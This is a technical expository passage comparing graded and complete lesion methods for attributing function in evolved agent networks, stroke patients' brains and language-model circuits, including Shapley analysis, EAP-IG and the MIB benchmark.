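An experimenter who distrusts levels near the baseline can stay near the other end of the path by damaging each component only slightly. In 2003, a group at Tel Aviv University tried this on small networks that control simulated agents. They treated a lesion as noise of adjustable strength and reduced it from severe to almost imperceptible. They calculated each neuron's contribution with a method they had developed earlier for complete lesions.

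### Functional contribution analysis

*Evolutionary Autonomous Agents* (Ruppin, 2001) describes the agents, which live on a grid of 30 × 30 cells with 250 items of poison scattered across it and 30 items of food in one corner. An agent can sense only its own cell and the three cells ahead, and it has 150 steps to eat as much food and as little poison as possible. Its network has 15 to 50 neurons, which either fire or stay silent. A genetic algorithm sets the connection strengths over 10,000 to 30,000 generations, so the researchers had to find out afterwards which neuron does what. By lesioning neurons one at a time, they found a "command neuron" that switches the agent from searching for the food zone to foraging in it.

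To measure contributions more generally, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, lesioned many combinations of neurons and looked for the numbers that best predict the results. Each neuron i has a contribution ci, and the predicted performance is

f(Σ mi·ci),

where mi is 1 if the neuron is intact and 0 if it is lesioned, and f is a smooth curve that never falls. The contributions, ignoring their signs, add up to 1. The algorithm starts with random contributions and fits the best curve f to them. It then adjusts the contributions to suit that curve, and repeats both steps until the squared prediction error stops shrinking. The group later named the method functional contribution analysis.

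The curve f contains information that a list of shares lacks. The two inputs of an AND gate get 0.5 each, as do those of an OR gate, and the Shapley value gives the same shares. But when the contributions of the intact inputs add up to 0.5, f is 0 for the AND gate and 1 for the OR gate.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested functional contribution analysis on a ten-neuron network that they had deliberately made hard to analyze. Lesioning one neuron at a time failed to detect three redundant neurons, and comparing activity with performance gave a high rating to a neuron with no influence. Functional contribution analysis avoided both errors. After training on 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations, its predictions for 230 test combinations had a correlation of 0.9978 with actual performance. For three evolved agents, the correlations were 0.9999, 0.9922 and 0.9967.

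The method assigns each neuron a single number, which is not enough for some networks. Suppose the output requires either neurons 1 and 2 together or neurons 3 and 4 together. Neurons 1 and 2 work as a pair but 1 and 3 don't, so c2 must be larger than c3. Neurons 3 and 4 work as a pair but 2 and 4 don't, so c3 must be larger than c2. No set of contributions can satisfy both. Ruppin reports that the more complex evolved networks needed extra terms for groups of neurons, and concludes that dividing a task among individual regions is "a gross oversimplification".

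### A lesion as a noisy channel

The group also found that the contributions depended strongly on how they disrupted a neuron. Silencing a neuron that normally fires on 80% of steps, for example, also lowers the average input to the neurons downstream. In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin used a gentler method called stochastic lesioning, in which the neuron keeps its average firing rate but fires at random, regardless of its input.

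The 2003 work made the damage adjustable. Its "informational lesioning method" treats a lesion as a noisy channel, the information theorists' term for a connection that sometimes corrupts the signals it carries. A simple channel of this kind replaces a neuron's output with a random one on a fraction p of steps and leaves it alone on the others. If the random outputs follow the neuron's usual firing rate, p = 0 is the intact neuron and p = 1 is stochastic lesioning. For a neuron that fires half the time, the damage is as follows:

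| Outputs replaced (p) | Outputs that actually change | Information lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 29% |
| 50% | 25% | 81% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

The last column measures how much uncertainty about the original output remains after seeing only the corrupted one. A lesion that replaces 50% of the outputs therefore removes 81% of the information, so a graded-lesion result means little unless the experimenter states which scale was used.

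On this channel, a participation level of 1 − p means that each output of each neuron is left fully intact with probability 1 − p and is otherwise replaced. Every graded lesion is therefore a random mixture of complete lesions of individual outputs. Average performance is then Owen's multilinear extension, with single outputs as the players instead of whole neurons. If the noise in all neurons were lowered together from p = 1 to p = 0, adding up each neuron's marginal effects along the way would give the sum of its outputs' Shapley values. The Tel Aviv group's main findings concern only the end of this path, where p approaches 0.

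### Three findings about weak lesions

Functional contribution analysis made more accurate predictions when the lesions were weaker. If the lesions to be predicted were also weak, simple arithmetic would explain much of this improvement. Suppose that corrupting either of two neurons does one unit of damage, and corrupting both does one extra unit. If each is corrupted independently with probability p, the expected damage is 2p from the separate effects plus p² from the extra unit. The extra damage is 20% of the total at p = 0.5 but only 0.5% at p = 0.01. A method that assigns one number to each neuron works best when effects nearly add up, as they do for weak lesions. Its accuracy on weak lesions is therefore little evidence of how the neurons interact in a badly damaged network.

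The group also found that very weak lesions can reveal a neuron's long-term effects on the network. In a hypothetical example, an error in neuron A spoils only the current step, while an error in neuron B, which holds a memory, spoils the current step and the next nine.

| Errors per step | Steps spoiled by A | Steps spoiled by B | B's part of the summed damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 67% |
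| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | 87% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 91% |

When errors are frequent, the effects of B's errors overlap and spoil almost every step, so further errors can't do much more harm. B is ten times as important as A when errors are rare, because each error then has its full effect before the next one occurs. A neuron like the command neuron, whose state determines what the agent does next, could easily have effects of this kind.

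The last column also illustrates the third finding, that the contributions tend towards limits as the lesion level falls. Any outcome that changes smoothly with the noise has a definite slope at p = 0, so we should expect such limits whether or not they measure importance well. On the simple channel, the slope is exactly the damage from replacing one output in an otherwise intact network, summed over all of the neuron's outputs.

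Measuring this slope takes many trials, because an agent's score also varies with the positions of the food and poison. A lesion one tenth as strong has about one tenth of the effect, and measuring that effect with the same relative precision takes about 100 times as many trials. That many trials are practical in a small simulation but would be very difficult to run with an animal.

### Backups and the slope at the intact state

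The Aumann–Shapley value averages slopes along the whole path from fully lesioned to intact, and a vanishing lesion measures only the slope at the end. The difference matters most when components back each other up. Let

G = min(1, s1 + s2),

so that either component can produce the full output alone. With both intact, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Weakening one component slightly changes nothing, and neither does removing it completely. Along the diagonal, however, the output rises until both levels reach 0.5. Each component has a slope of 1 over this half of the path, so each receives an Aumann–Shapley share of 0.5. The Shapley shares are also 0.5, as for any OR gate.

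Lesioning both components at once does reveal the backup, but how soon depends on the kind of grading:

| Level of both components | Damage when scaled | Average damage when present by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Scaling has no effect until both components have lost half their strength. Random removal does some damage at any level, because it occasionally removes both components. But this damage is proportional to the square of the lesion level, so its slope at the intact state is still zero.

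Converting the slopes into relative contributions can make the error worse. If a third component is added so that the output is G + 0.1·s3, that component supplies one eleventh of the intact output but is the only one with a slope above zero. As the lesion size approaches zero, its share of the credit therefore approaches 100%.

In the earlier example, F = max(0, 6·s1 + 2·s2 − 7), the slopes at the intact state are 6 and 2, so the limit gives sensible contributions of 0.75 and 0.25, the same as the Aumann–Shapley shares. The two methods agree here because the slopes keep the same ratio wherever the output is above zero.

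The limits measure how sensitive the normal network is to small errors in each component. The Tel Aviv group interpret them as the importance of the neurons in the intact network. There is a good argument for this, since a neuron that matters only in states the network never enters in normal use is arguably not important to normal functioning. Sensitivity is useful to know, but it is not the same as what a component supplies. The two components of G produce the intact system's entire output, yet the limit is zero for both. The gradient shortcuts that researchers use on language models calculate a similar slope and can miss backups for the same reason.

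### Complete lesions in combination

The group also developed multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, which Keinan and colleagues introduced in 2004. It replaces the fitted contributions with Shapley values, and neuroscientists have since applied it to stroke patients. For a network of ten neurons, it requires measuring performance under all 1,024 combinations of complete lesions. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* presents variants for larger networks, where this would be impractical. Unlike functional contribution analysis, the Shapley value doesn't require the network to fit a particular formula. In the example with two pairs of neurons, it gives each neuron a quarter. But these shares don't predict the effect of a new combination of lesions.

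An extension of the analysis measures how two components interact. It takes the Shapley value of the pair, treated as a single component, and subtracts each member's value when the other is lesioned. For an AND gate the result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, which indicates synergy. For G it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. Binary lesions can therefore show whether two inputs back each other up or are both required, but not how the inputs are weighted.

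Fakhar and Hilgetag applied both analyses to the Space Invaders network, using about 70,000 combinations of lesions to its 19 neurons and 51 connections. The strongest synergy was between neuron 0's connection to itself and the input from neuron −4, the pair responsible for the agent freezing. The input received a large negative share, although it had looked unimportant when removed alone.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Lesions that changed these correlations more also lowered the score more, which seemed to confirm the misleading single-lesion results. But the changes in correlation were unrelated to the Shapley shares. Two measurements that both remove one component at a time can agree and still miss the same interaction.

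Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret a share of 80 points as about 23% of the intact network's score of 337. Shapley shares add up to the difference between the intact and the fully lesioned score, so this is correct only if a fully lesioned network scores nothing. Even an agent that moves at random scores 148. The experiments also don't show how strong the self-connection has to be, because they either kept it or cut it. At 70% of its strength, it might still suppress neuron 0 or might let the agent freeze.

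### Removing only a neuron's memory

Saggie-Wexler and colleagues used a different kind of partial damage, removing one property of a neuron and leaving the rest intact. Their agents had to stand still on food for an exact number of steps before they could eat it. Some neurons accumulated input over time, with a memory factor between 0 and 1 that determined how much carried over to the next step. The researchers set this factor to zero in every combination of neurons and calculated the Shapley values.

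In an agent that counts to seven, the memory of one neuron contributed most to performance, although it changed that neuron's firing on only about 3% of all steps. Another neuron had the highest possible memory factor, but its memory contributed almost nothing. Neither the size of a neuron's memory factor nor how often the memory changed the neuron's firing showed whether the agent needed that memory.

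The researchers only switched memory on or off, but their equations show what graded lesions could add. Suppose a neuron receives a constant input of 0.03 and fires when its accumulated total exceeds 0.05, the threshold in their networks. At each step, the new total is 0.03 plus the memory factor times the old total.

| Memory factor | Step on which the neuron first fires |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 3 |
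| 0.43 | 4 |
| 0.41 | 5 |
| 0.40 | Never |
| 0 | Never |

Suppose a neuron's intact memory value is 0.43. Removing the memory completely shows only that the neuron's normal firing depends on it. Reducing the value slightly, to 0.429, leaves the timing unchanged, so the slope is zero. Reducing it to 0.41 makes the neuron fire one step late, which could make an agent miscount and lose its food. Only intermediate lesions show how small a loss of memory is enough to change the timing.

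### Larger networks

*Neuron Shapley* applied complete lesions to a much larger network, the image classifier Inception-v3, with 17,216 filters. Ghorbani and Zou used mean lesions. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

They also compared their scores with conductance. In some tests, they removed harmful filters to make a gender classifier fairer or to protect Inception-v3 from images that an attacker had altered.

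| Test | Shapley value | Conductance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on carousels without the top 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Accuracy on carousels without the top 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on a balanced set of faces after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images after repair (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

In the first two rows, a lower figure means that the method found filters that were more important. The Shapley value did better in every test, but this is weak evidence against grading, because the tests consist of complete removals and the Shapley value is an average over complete removals. Conductance also weakens the input rather than the filters, and its scores for filters in different layers are not parts of one total. The comparison did not include a graded lesion of the filters themselves.

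Training can change how much a network depends on a few components. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second version of the gender classifier with dropout, which switches off random filters during training, here with a probability of one half. This version was about three percentage points less accurate but still worked without almost half of its filters. Removing the top 30 still ruined its performance. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* reports that regularisation, a group of training methods that discourage a network from fitting its examples too closely, concentrates computation in a few hubs. Complete lesions can identify such hubs but can't show whether a hub fails gradually or all at once.

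In a large network, the Shapley value may also depend less on badly damaged states than its formula suggests. To save time, Ghorbani and Zou removed filters in random order and stopped once performance fell below a set threshold, counting all later effects as zero. This made the calculation nearly ten times faster, which suggests performance usually fell below the threshold after the network lost roughly a tenth of its filters. If so, almost all the credit comes from networks that are at least 90% intact. But each filter in those networks is either present or absent, and removing a random 5% of the filters may have a very different effect from scaling every filter to 95%.

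## Simulated and real brain lesions

A stroke rarely destroys a brain region completely. It may destroy 3% of one region, 40% of its neighbour and none of a third, so stroke patients have graded lesions that researchers could not create deliberately. Since 2009, neuroscientists have used data from such patients to estimate Shapley values for brain regions. In *Multiperturbation analysis of distributed neural networks*, Kaufman, Serfaty and colleagues began with 23 people whose strokes had damaged the right hemisphere, to find the regions where damage causes spatial neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space. But the Shapley value requires brains in which each region is either fully intact or fully destroyed, and almost no patient has such a brain.

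### From scans to Shapley values

Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, examined how to make the estimate. They used brain scans from 148 patients, along with each patient's score on a standard scale of stroke symptoms. The scores ranged from 0 (no symptoms) to 21. For each patient, they measured the percentage of each brain region that the lesion covered, using eight regions per hemisphere.

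They then turned the percentages into binary patterns. For each region, they found the median amount of damage among patients who had any there. The region counted as lesioned in patients above the median and as intact in everyone else.

Eight regions can be present or absent in 256 combinations, but the left-hemisphere patients had only 37 different patterns and the right-hemisphere patients 40. The researchers therefore trained a machine-learning model to predict the score from the pattern, and put its predictions for all 256 combinations into Shapley's formula. Most values of V(S) in such a calculation are predicted rather than measured. Using only 100 random orders ranked the regions almost the same as the full calculation did, with rank correlations of 0.98 on the left and 0.95 on the right.

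### What a threshold discards

A threshold makes patients with different injuries look the same. The 37 left-hemisphere patterns came from 77 patients, many of whom differed in both damage and symptoms. A uniform threshold of 50% would have left only 4 patterns on the left and 6 on the right, because strokes usually destroy only a small fraction of a large structure such as a lobe of the cortex.

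A median threshold preserves more patterns, but the amount of damage that counts as a lesion then varies by region and sample. Ofir-Geva, Meilijson and colleagues, in *Use of multi-perturbation Shapley analysis in lesion studies of functional networks*, studied arm movement in 107 stroke patients. Among those with any damage to the medial temporal lobe, the median loss there was 0.9% after left-sided strokes and 6.7% after right-sided ones. A median threshold would therefore count a 2% loss as a lesion on the left but not on the right.

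Thresholding can even reverse the apparent effect of a lesion. In the running example, F = max(0, 6·s1 + 2·s2 − 7), suppose each level is the fraction of tissue that survives, and a component counts as lesioned once it has lost 20% of its tissue. A patient who has lost 10% of component 1 scores 0.4 but counts as intact. A patient who has lost 25% of component 2 scores 0.5 and counts as lesioned. If these are the only two patients, losing component 2 seems to improve performance.

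To see what the percentages add, Zavaglia and colleagues trained one version of their 2016 model on percentages and another on binary patterns. They tested both on the binary patterns of patients left out of training.

| Measure | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical error in the score, trained on percentages | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Typical error in the score, trained on binary patterns | 5.6 | 6.0 |
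| Rank correlation between the two sets of Shapley values, linear model | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Rank correlation between the two sets of Shapley values, nonlinear model | 0.81 | 0.46 |

The percentages improved the predictions only slightly, but with the linear model they completely changed which regions seemed important. However, correlations across eight regions are imprecise, and the choice of model also mattered. When trained on the same data, the linear and nonlinear models ranked the regions differently, with rank correlations between 0.17 and 0.78. Since nobody knows the patients' true Shapley values, the comparison can't show which version came closer to them.

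The researchers preferred binary training for their data because the model trained on percentages predicted only a few distinct scores for the 256 combinations. They recommend percentages for small samples, where merging patterns wastes more information, if the two versions predict about equally well.

Ofir-Geva and colleagues explain that percentages cause difficulty here because a model based mostly on cases of partial damage has to extrapolate to predict the effect of complete removal. Their own predictor uses no threshold. It gives more weight to patients whose damage resembles the required combination, and it includes two imaginary patients, one with an intact brain and a perfect score and one with no working regions and a score of zero. They also divide the damage in each region by the largest loss that any patient had there, so "fully lesioned" means only as damaged as that region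 was in the worst-affected patient. The predictor explained 7.2% of the variation in arm scores after left-sided strokes and 13.1% after right-sided ones, so their Shapley values rest on weak predictions.

### A test with known answers

Simulation lets researchers compare an estimate with the truth. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, took the real lesion patterns of 581 stroke patients, divided the brain into 41 regions, and simulated the patients' performance. A single region determined performance in each of 41 models, and another 50 models used pairs of regions. In the binary versions, performance depended on whether damage to a region exceeded the median for that region. In the graded versions, it depended on the fraction of intact tissue.

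The researchers then tried to recover the chosen regions with four methods:

- Lesion-symptom correlation relates the percentage of damage in one region at a time to performance.
- Lesion-symptom mapping applies the median threshold and compares patients with and without a lesion in one region at a time.
- Multi-area pattern prediction trains a model on all the regions and measures how much its predictions worsen without each one.
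- Shapley analysis also trains a model on all the regions, and uses it to predict performance for the combinations it needs.

Correlation always received percentages and mapping always received binary lesions. The other two methods received percentages when performance was graded and binary lesions when it was binary. Accuracy is the percentage of regions that a method correctly classified as contributing or not contributing:

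| Simulated performance | Correlation | Mapping | Pattern prediction | Shapley analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One region, binary | 33% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| One region, graded | 29% | 46% | 96% | 95% |
| Two regions, synergy, binary | 22% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Two regions, synergy, graded | 19% | 33% | 53% | 59% |
| Two regions, redundancy, binary | 39% | 47% | 98% | 93% |
| Two regions, redundancy, graded | 19% | 33% | 52% | 64% |
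| Two regions, mutual inhibition, binary | 41% | 47% | 95% | 95% |
| Two regions, mutual inhibition, graded | 23% | 45% | 79% | 94% |

Nearly all the errors were false alarms. In the graded single-region models, mapping always found the right region but also implicated about 22 of the other 40 regions. In *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, the source of the 581 lesion patterns, Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014) had traced such errors to correlations in natural damage. If strokes that damage the important region usually damage its neighbour too, patients with damage to the neighbour will also perform badly.

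Correcting for the total size of each stroke raised mapping accuracy to 71% for binary performance and 62% for graded performance in the single-region models. It reduced the credit given to wrong regions from 88% to 26% with binary performance, but only from 87% to 83% with graded performance.

Shapley analysis and pattern prediction also produced many false alarms when two regions contributed by degrees, but most were small. For graded synergy, Shapley analysis gave 18% of the credit to wrong regions, compared with 87% for mapping. The lower accuracy is probably due to the use of a regression tree, a model that predicts by splitting patients into groups. One split per region can reproduce a binary rule exactly, whereas a smooth decline needs many splits, some of which may fall on neighbouring regions with similar damage.

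The study does not show that graded information helped. Correlation used percentages and did worse than mapping in every row of the table, even when performance was graded. But correlation also used a different statistical test and a less strict criterion for significance, so the percentages may not be the reason. Shapley analysis was less accurate in the graded models, but the lesion data and the simulated performance changed together. To isolate the value of percentages, both runs would need graded performance, with the method receiving percentages in one and binary lesions in the other. Nobody ran that comparison.

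The binary models were also unusually favourable to methods that use a threshold, because the threshold in the lesion data also determined performance. In real patients, nobody knows how much damage makes a region fail, or whether there is such a threshold. For Shapley analysis and pattern prediction, the researchers also tried two or three ways of preparing the training data and kept the most accurate result, which is possible only when the correct answer is already known.

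The simulated interactions could not have revealed a difference between Shapley and Aumann–Shapley shares. Graded synergy was the product of the two regions' intact fractions, and graded redundancy was their average. The two rules always agree for functions of these forms. Unlike binary redundancy, which was an OR gate, the average doesn't let one region back up the other, since losing either one always lowers performance.

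The researchers modeled mutual inhibition with the formula 2xy/(x² + y²), which is highest when the two regions are equally intact, and set performance to 1 when both were gone. Restoring one region to a brain that lacks both lowers performance from 1 to 0, and restoring the other raises it back to 1. Each region's exact Shapley share is therefore 0, as is its Aumann–Shapley share. Shapley analysis could still "find" these regions because the gains and losses across sampled orders rarely cancel exactly, and in the models without noise any nonzero share counted as finding a region. The study thus tested whether the methods could locate the contributing regions, not whether they divided the outcome correctly.

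The two methods that consider all regions together still did better when the researchers added random noise. With 10% noise in the binary single-region models, both reached 98%, compared with 77% for correlation and 74% for mapping. The researchers ignored very small contributions in the noisy data, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table, where the two simpler methods scored lower.

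Results are worse with smaller samples. Ofir-Geva and colleagues simulated 120 sets of three regions, where the outcome was the sum of the regions' intact fractions. With samples of 49 and 58 patients, their method missed about a quarter of the contributing regions and falsely implicated 10% to 15% of the others.

### Neglect and motor deficits

Two studies of real deficits kept the damage as percentages and made the test results binary instead. Toba, Zavaglia and colleagues (2020), in *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention*, examined 25 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. They measured the damage to 11 bundles of nerve fibres and treated the rest of the brain as a twelfth component. The patients marked the middle of lines and crossed out bells or letters scattered over a page, and the researchers classified each result as normal or abnormal.

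This classification also discards information. One patient found 12 of 15 bells on the left and all 15 on the right, while another found none on the left and 13 on the right. Both count as abnormal, although the second patient's deficit is far more severe.

Two bundles had positive shares on all three tests: the optic radiations, which carry visual signals, and the inferior fronto-occipital fasciculus, which links the back of the brain to the front. The anterior cingulum always had a negative share, as if damage to it improved performance. The second branch of the superior longitudinal fasciculus seemed to help patients find bells but hinder them in finding letters. Toba and colleagues suggest that letters may prompt people to scan from left to right. But each test used a different type of model, the one that predicted it best, and the 2016 study had shown that the type of model can change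 the shares. With only 19 to 24 patients per test and 4,096 combinations, such reversals are weak evidence about the brain.

In *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) studied a larger sample of 272 patients and divided the brain into 150 regions and fibre bundles, plus the rest. They classified left-sided arm and leg movement as normal or impaired. After calculating the shares, they repeatedly merged the least important regions into the rest of the brain. Three structures in the right hemisphere remained: the internal capsule, the corticospinal tract and a pathway from the cortex to the cerebellum. The first two are well known to carry movement commands.

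The model classified 95% of patients correctly, compared with 80% when the researchers shuffled the results at random. But only 30 patients had a left-sided deficit, so labelling every patient normal would have been correct for 89%. The analysis also failed to identify the primary motor cortex. Toba and colleagues suggest this was because few patients had lesions there and some had recovered by the time they were tested, six months after their strokes.

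### Regions that are damaged together

Blood vessels determine which regions a stroke damages together. Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, argues that this pattern of damage, more than the complexity of brain function, is the main reason to analyse all regions at once. In the motor study, damage to the corticospinal tract correlated strongly with damage to the internal capsule. If two regions always had identical damage, no method could determine from these patients which one mattered.

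Sperber and Umarova (2024), in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, doubt that the simulations show how well these methods work on real deficits. They used lasso regression, which considers all regions together but keeps only the most useful ones, on data from 180 patients. When they simulated a deficit caused by a single region, the method identified that region almost perfectly. They then applied it to measured deficits in attention and in copying or assembling shapes, using 100 random samples of 120 patients each. The selected regions varied drastically from sample to sample.

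They didn't test Shapley analysis, but the problem they describe applies to it. Shapley analysis uses predictions from a model that learns associations, and such a model can use damage in one region as a proxy for damage in another. Researchers running an experiment choose which components to lesion and how severely, whereas the severity of damage in stroke patients depends on the blood supply and may also be correlated with age and other illnesses. Toba and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 study that Shapley analysis depends heavily on predictors that correlated damage can bias.

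### Extent of damage and strength of function

Even a perfect measurement of the damage would differ from a participation level as scaling defines it. Scaling a component to 0.5 halves its whole contribution, whereas a stroke that destroys half of a region may remove all the cells for one task and leave those for another untouched. Toba and colleagues note that anatomical regions can combine several functional units, so the percentage of lost tissue may be a poor measure of lost function.

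Fibre bundles show the difference. A thin lesion straight across a bundle could destroy 5% of its volume and cut every fibre, while a lesion along its length could destroy half the volume and leave half the fibres working. The 2020 study measured damage as a percentage of the bundle's volume, and it notes that an average for the whole bundle hides where the damage lies. Strokes also destroy neighbouring cells together, whereas a random loss of interchangeable cells would come close to scaling.

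Even if percentages were treated as participation levels, the data would not trace a path. Each patient supplies one point, usually with some regions damaged and many intact, and nobody measures the same brain as its regions go from fully lesioned to intact. Points from different patients may not belong to the same function of these levels, because brains differ and reorganise after a stroke.

Patients whose regions had all lost the same fraction would lie on the Aumann–Shapley path, but researchers could not learn from them the effect of changing each region separately. In the running example, researchers could learn that the output follows max(0, 8t − 7), but not that component 1 supplies 6 of the 8 units. A model trained on varied lesions could estimate the separate effects, but only by extrapolating to uniformly damaged brains, which strokes do not produce. Game theorists have defined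 Shapley values for partial participation. Ofir-Geva and colleagues consider these values a close match for graded damage, but think they cannot be computed or tested statistically.

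## Tests on language models

Researchers can lesion any component of a language model to any degree and rerun the same model, which is impossible with a stroke patient. But language models have many components. GPT-2 small has more than 30,000 connections between its internal units, and GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family, has 2,235,025. Lesioning each connection separately takes one run per connection for each input, and grading the lesions multiplies the number of runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effects with derivatives, then lesion large groups of connections to check the estimates.

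### One derivative instead of a lesion

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, is the single-derivative estimate that Hanna and colleagues set out to improve with IG-inputs. If a connection carries the signal z on the actual input and z′ on a corrupted one, the estimated change in the loss L, a measure of how badly the model performs, is

(z′ − z) × ∂L/∂v,

where v is the input to the receiving unit, and the derivative comes from the intact model. One run on each input and one backward pass give the scores of all the connections. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) ranks the connections by these scores and keeps the top ones as a circuit, meaning the part of the model that carries out the task.

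The estimate fails when the response has saturated. Suppose a model chooses between "are" and "is", and the probability of "are" is 1/(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin between the two words' raw scores, or logits. The margin is 6, so the probability is 99.8%. One connection supplies 8 units of this margin, and replacing its signal would lower the margin to −2 and the probability to 11.9%. But at a margin of 6 the probability curve is almost flat, so the derivative predicts hardly any change:

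| Method | Drop in probability |
| --- | --- |
| Derivative in the intact model | 0.02 |
| Average of derivatives at levels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 | 0.78 |
| Actual lesion | 0.88 |

IG-inputs averages derivatives over several levels to fix this. Circuit researchers usually call the method EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). It changes all the connections together, whereas in the table above only one connection changes.

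### Does averaging find better circuits?

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 small by keeping the connections in a circuit intact and giving all the others their values on the corrupted input. If the model's performance is b on the actual input, b′ on the corrupted input and m with only the circuit intact, then

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

A value of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the whole model. On six tasks, the study compared three ways of choosing the circuit: the single derivative, EAP-IG, and the measured effects of lesioning each connection alone.

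The single derivative did worst on subject–verb agreement. Its circuit had zero faithfulness until it reached 1,000 connections, partly because the method selected many attention heads without selecting anything that fed into them. EAP-IG avoided this problem. It also did much better on the task of naming an object's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. On the task with Mary and John, both derivative methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real lesions quickly passed 0.8.

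Saturation explains part of this pattern. The two tasks with the largest gaps between EAP-IG and the single derivative are scored by probabilities, which flatten near 0 and 1. The task with Mary and John uses the difference between two logits, which has no such limits. But EAP-IG also had a clear advantage on naming the country of a capital city, another task scored by logits.

EAP-IG does not seem to do better because it estimates the effects of single lesions more accurately. Hanna and colleagues found that its errors were not consistently smaller than those of the single derivative. Its scores had a higher linear correlation with the measured effects, above 0.8 on every task, but the single derivative's ranking of all the connections was closer to the ranking by measured effect. EAP-IG matched that ranking better only among roughly the top 50 connections.

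This may be because a circuit with 1% or 2% of the connections leaves almost everything else corrupted. Single lesions measure what a connection does in a nearly intact model, whereas EAP-IG also uses derivatives from inputs that are mostly corrupted. On the category task, one version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 connections, but single lesions did not. Hanna and colleagues warn that this circuit may omit components that work against the correct answer in the full model.

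### The MIB benchmark

To compare methods on common tasks, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025. Each method ranks a model's connections or units. Researchers then keep a proportion k of the model, starting with the highest-ranked parts, and measure the circuit's faithfulness F(k). Arora and colleagues give the two scores that summarise the resulting curve:

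CPR = ∫₀¹ F(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − F(k)| dk.

These integrals run over circuit size, not participation levels. At every size, each component is either fully present or fully replaced.

CPR is higher when a circuit performs better, while CMD measures how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's, so a lower CMD is better. The two measures can rank circuits differently when a circuit outperforms the full model. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 at half of the sizes and 1 at the rest has a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. If the 0.8 is replaced by 1.4, CPR improves to 1.2, but CMD worsens to 0.2. CMD is the better measure for studying how the model itself produces its answers.

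Arora and colleagues report the following CMD scores for Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Method | Mary and John | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connections: single derivative | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Connections: single derivative, mean baseline | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
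| Connections: interpolated inputs (EAP-IG) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Connections: interpolated activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Connections: RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Units: single derivative | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Units: interpolated | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

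Following a path did not help on connections. The single derivative averaged 0.08 (lower is better), compared with 0.10 for interpolated inputs and 0.16 for interpolated activations. The first two tasks left almost no room for improvement, and the path methods were mostly worse on the harder ones. Interpolation did help on whole units, lowering the average from 0.45 to 0.41, but nearly all of this gain came from the two easiest tasks.

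Other choices mattered more. Replacing the counterfactual baseline with an average nearly doubled the error of the single derivative, and ranking whole units instead of connections made that error more than five times as large.

### RelP and the half rule

RelP (relevance patching) matches the derivative averaged along a path, but without using a path. It takes one derivative in a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output on the given input. The copy fixes three quantities at their values on that input: the attention weights, the normalisation factors, and the nonlinear part of each neuron's response. Most of the remaining operations are linear, so their derivatives are constant and don't need averaging.

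Each neuron in Llama 3.1 still multiplies two signals that both depend on the input. Suppose the signals are 3 and 2, so their product is 6. Multiplying each signal by its derivative gives 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 3 = 6, which add up to 12. RelP therefore halves the derivatives at each multiplication, giving each signal 3. Arora and colleagues prove that this "half rule" restores efficiency in their linearised model.

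The half rule gives the same Aumann–Shapley shares of the product as a path integral from zero, without computing the intermediate states. This works because when both signals are at a fraction t of their final strength, the derivatives are at the same fraction of their final values, and the average of t from 0 to 1 is 1/2. The two methods no longer agree when the baseline is a counterfactual input. For example, if the signals are 3 and 2 on the original input and 1 and 1 on the counterfactual, the product changes by 5, but the halved derivatives account for only 2 × 2/2 + 1 × 3/2 = 3.5.

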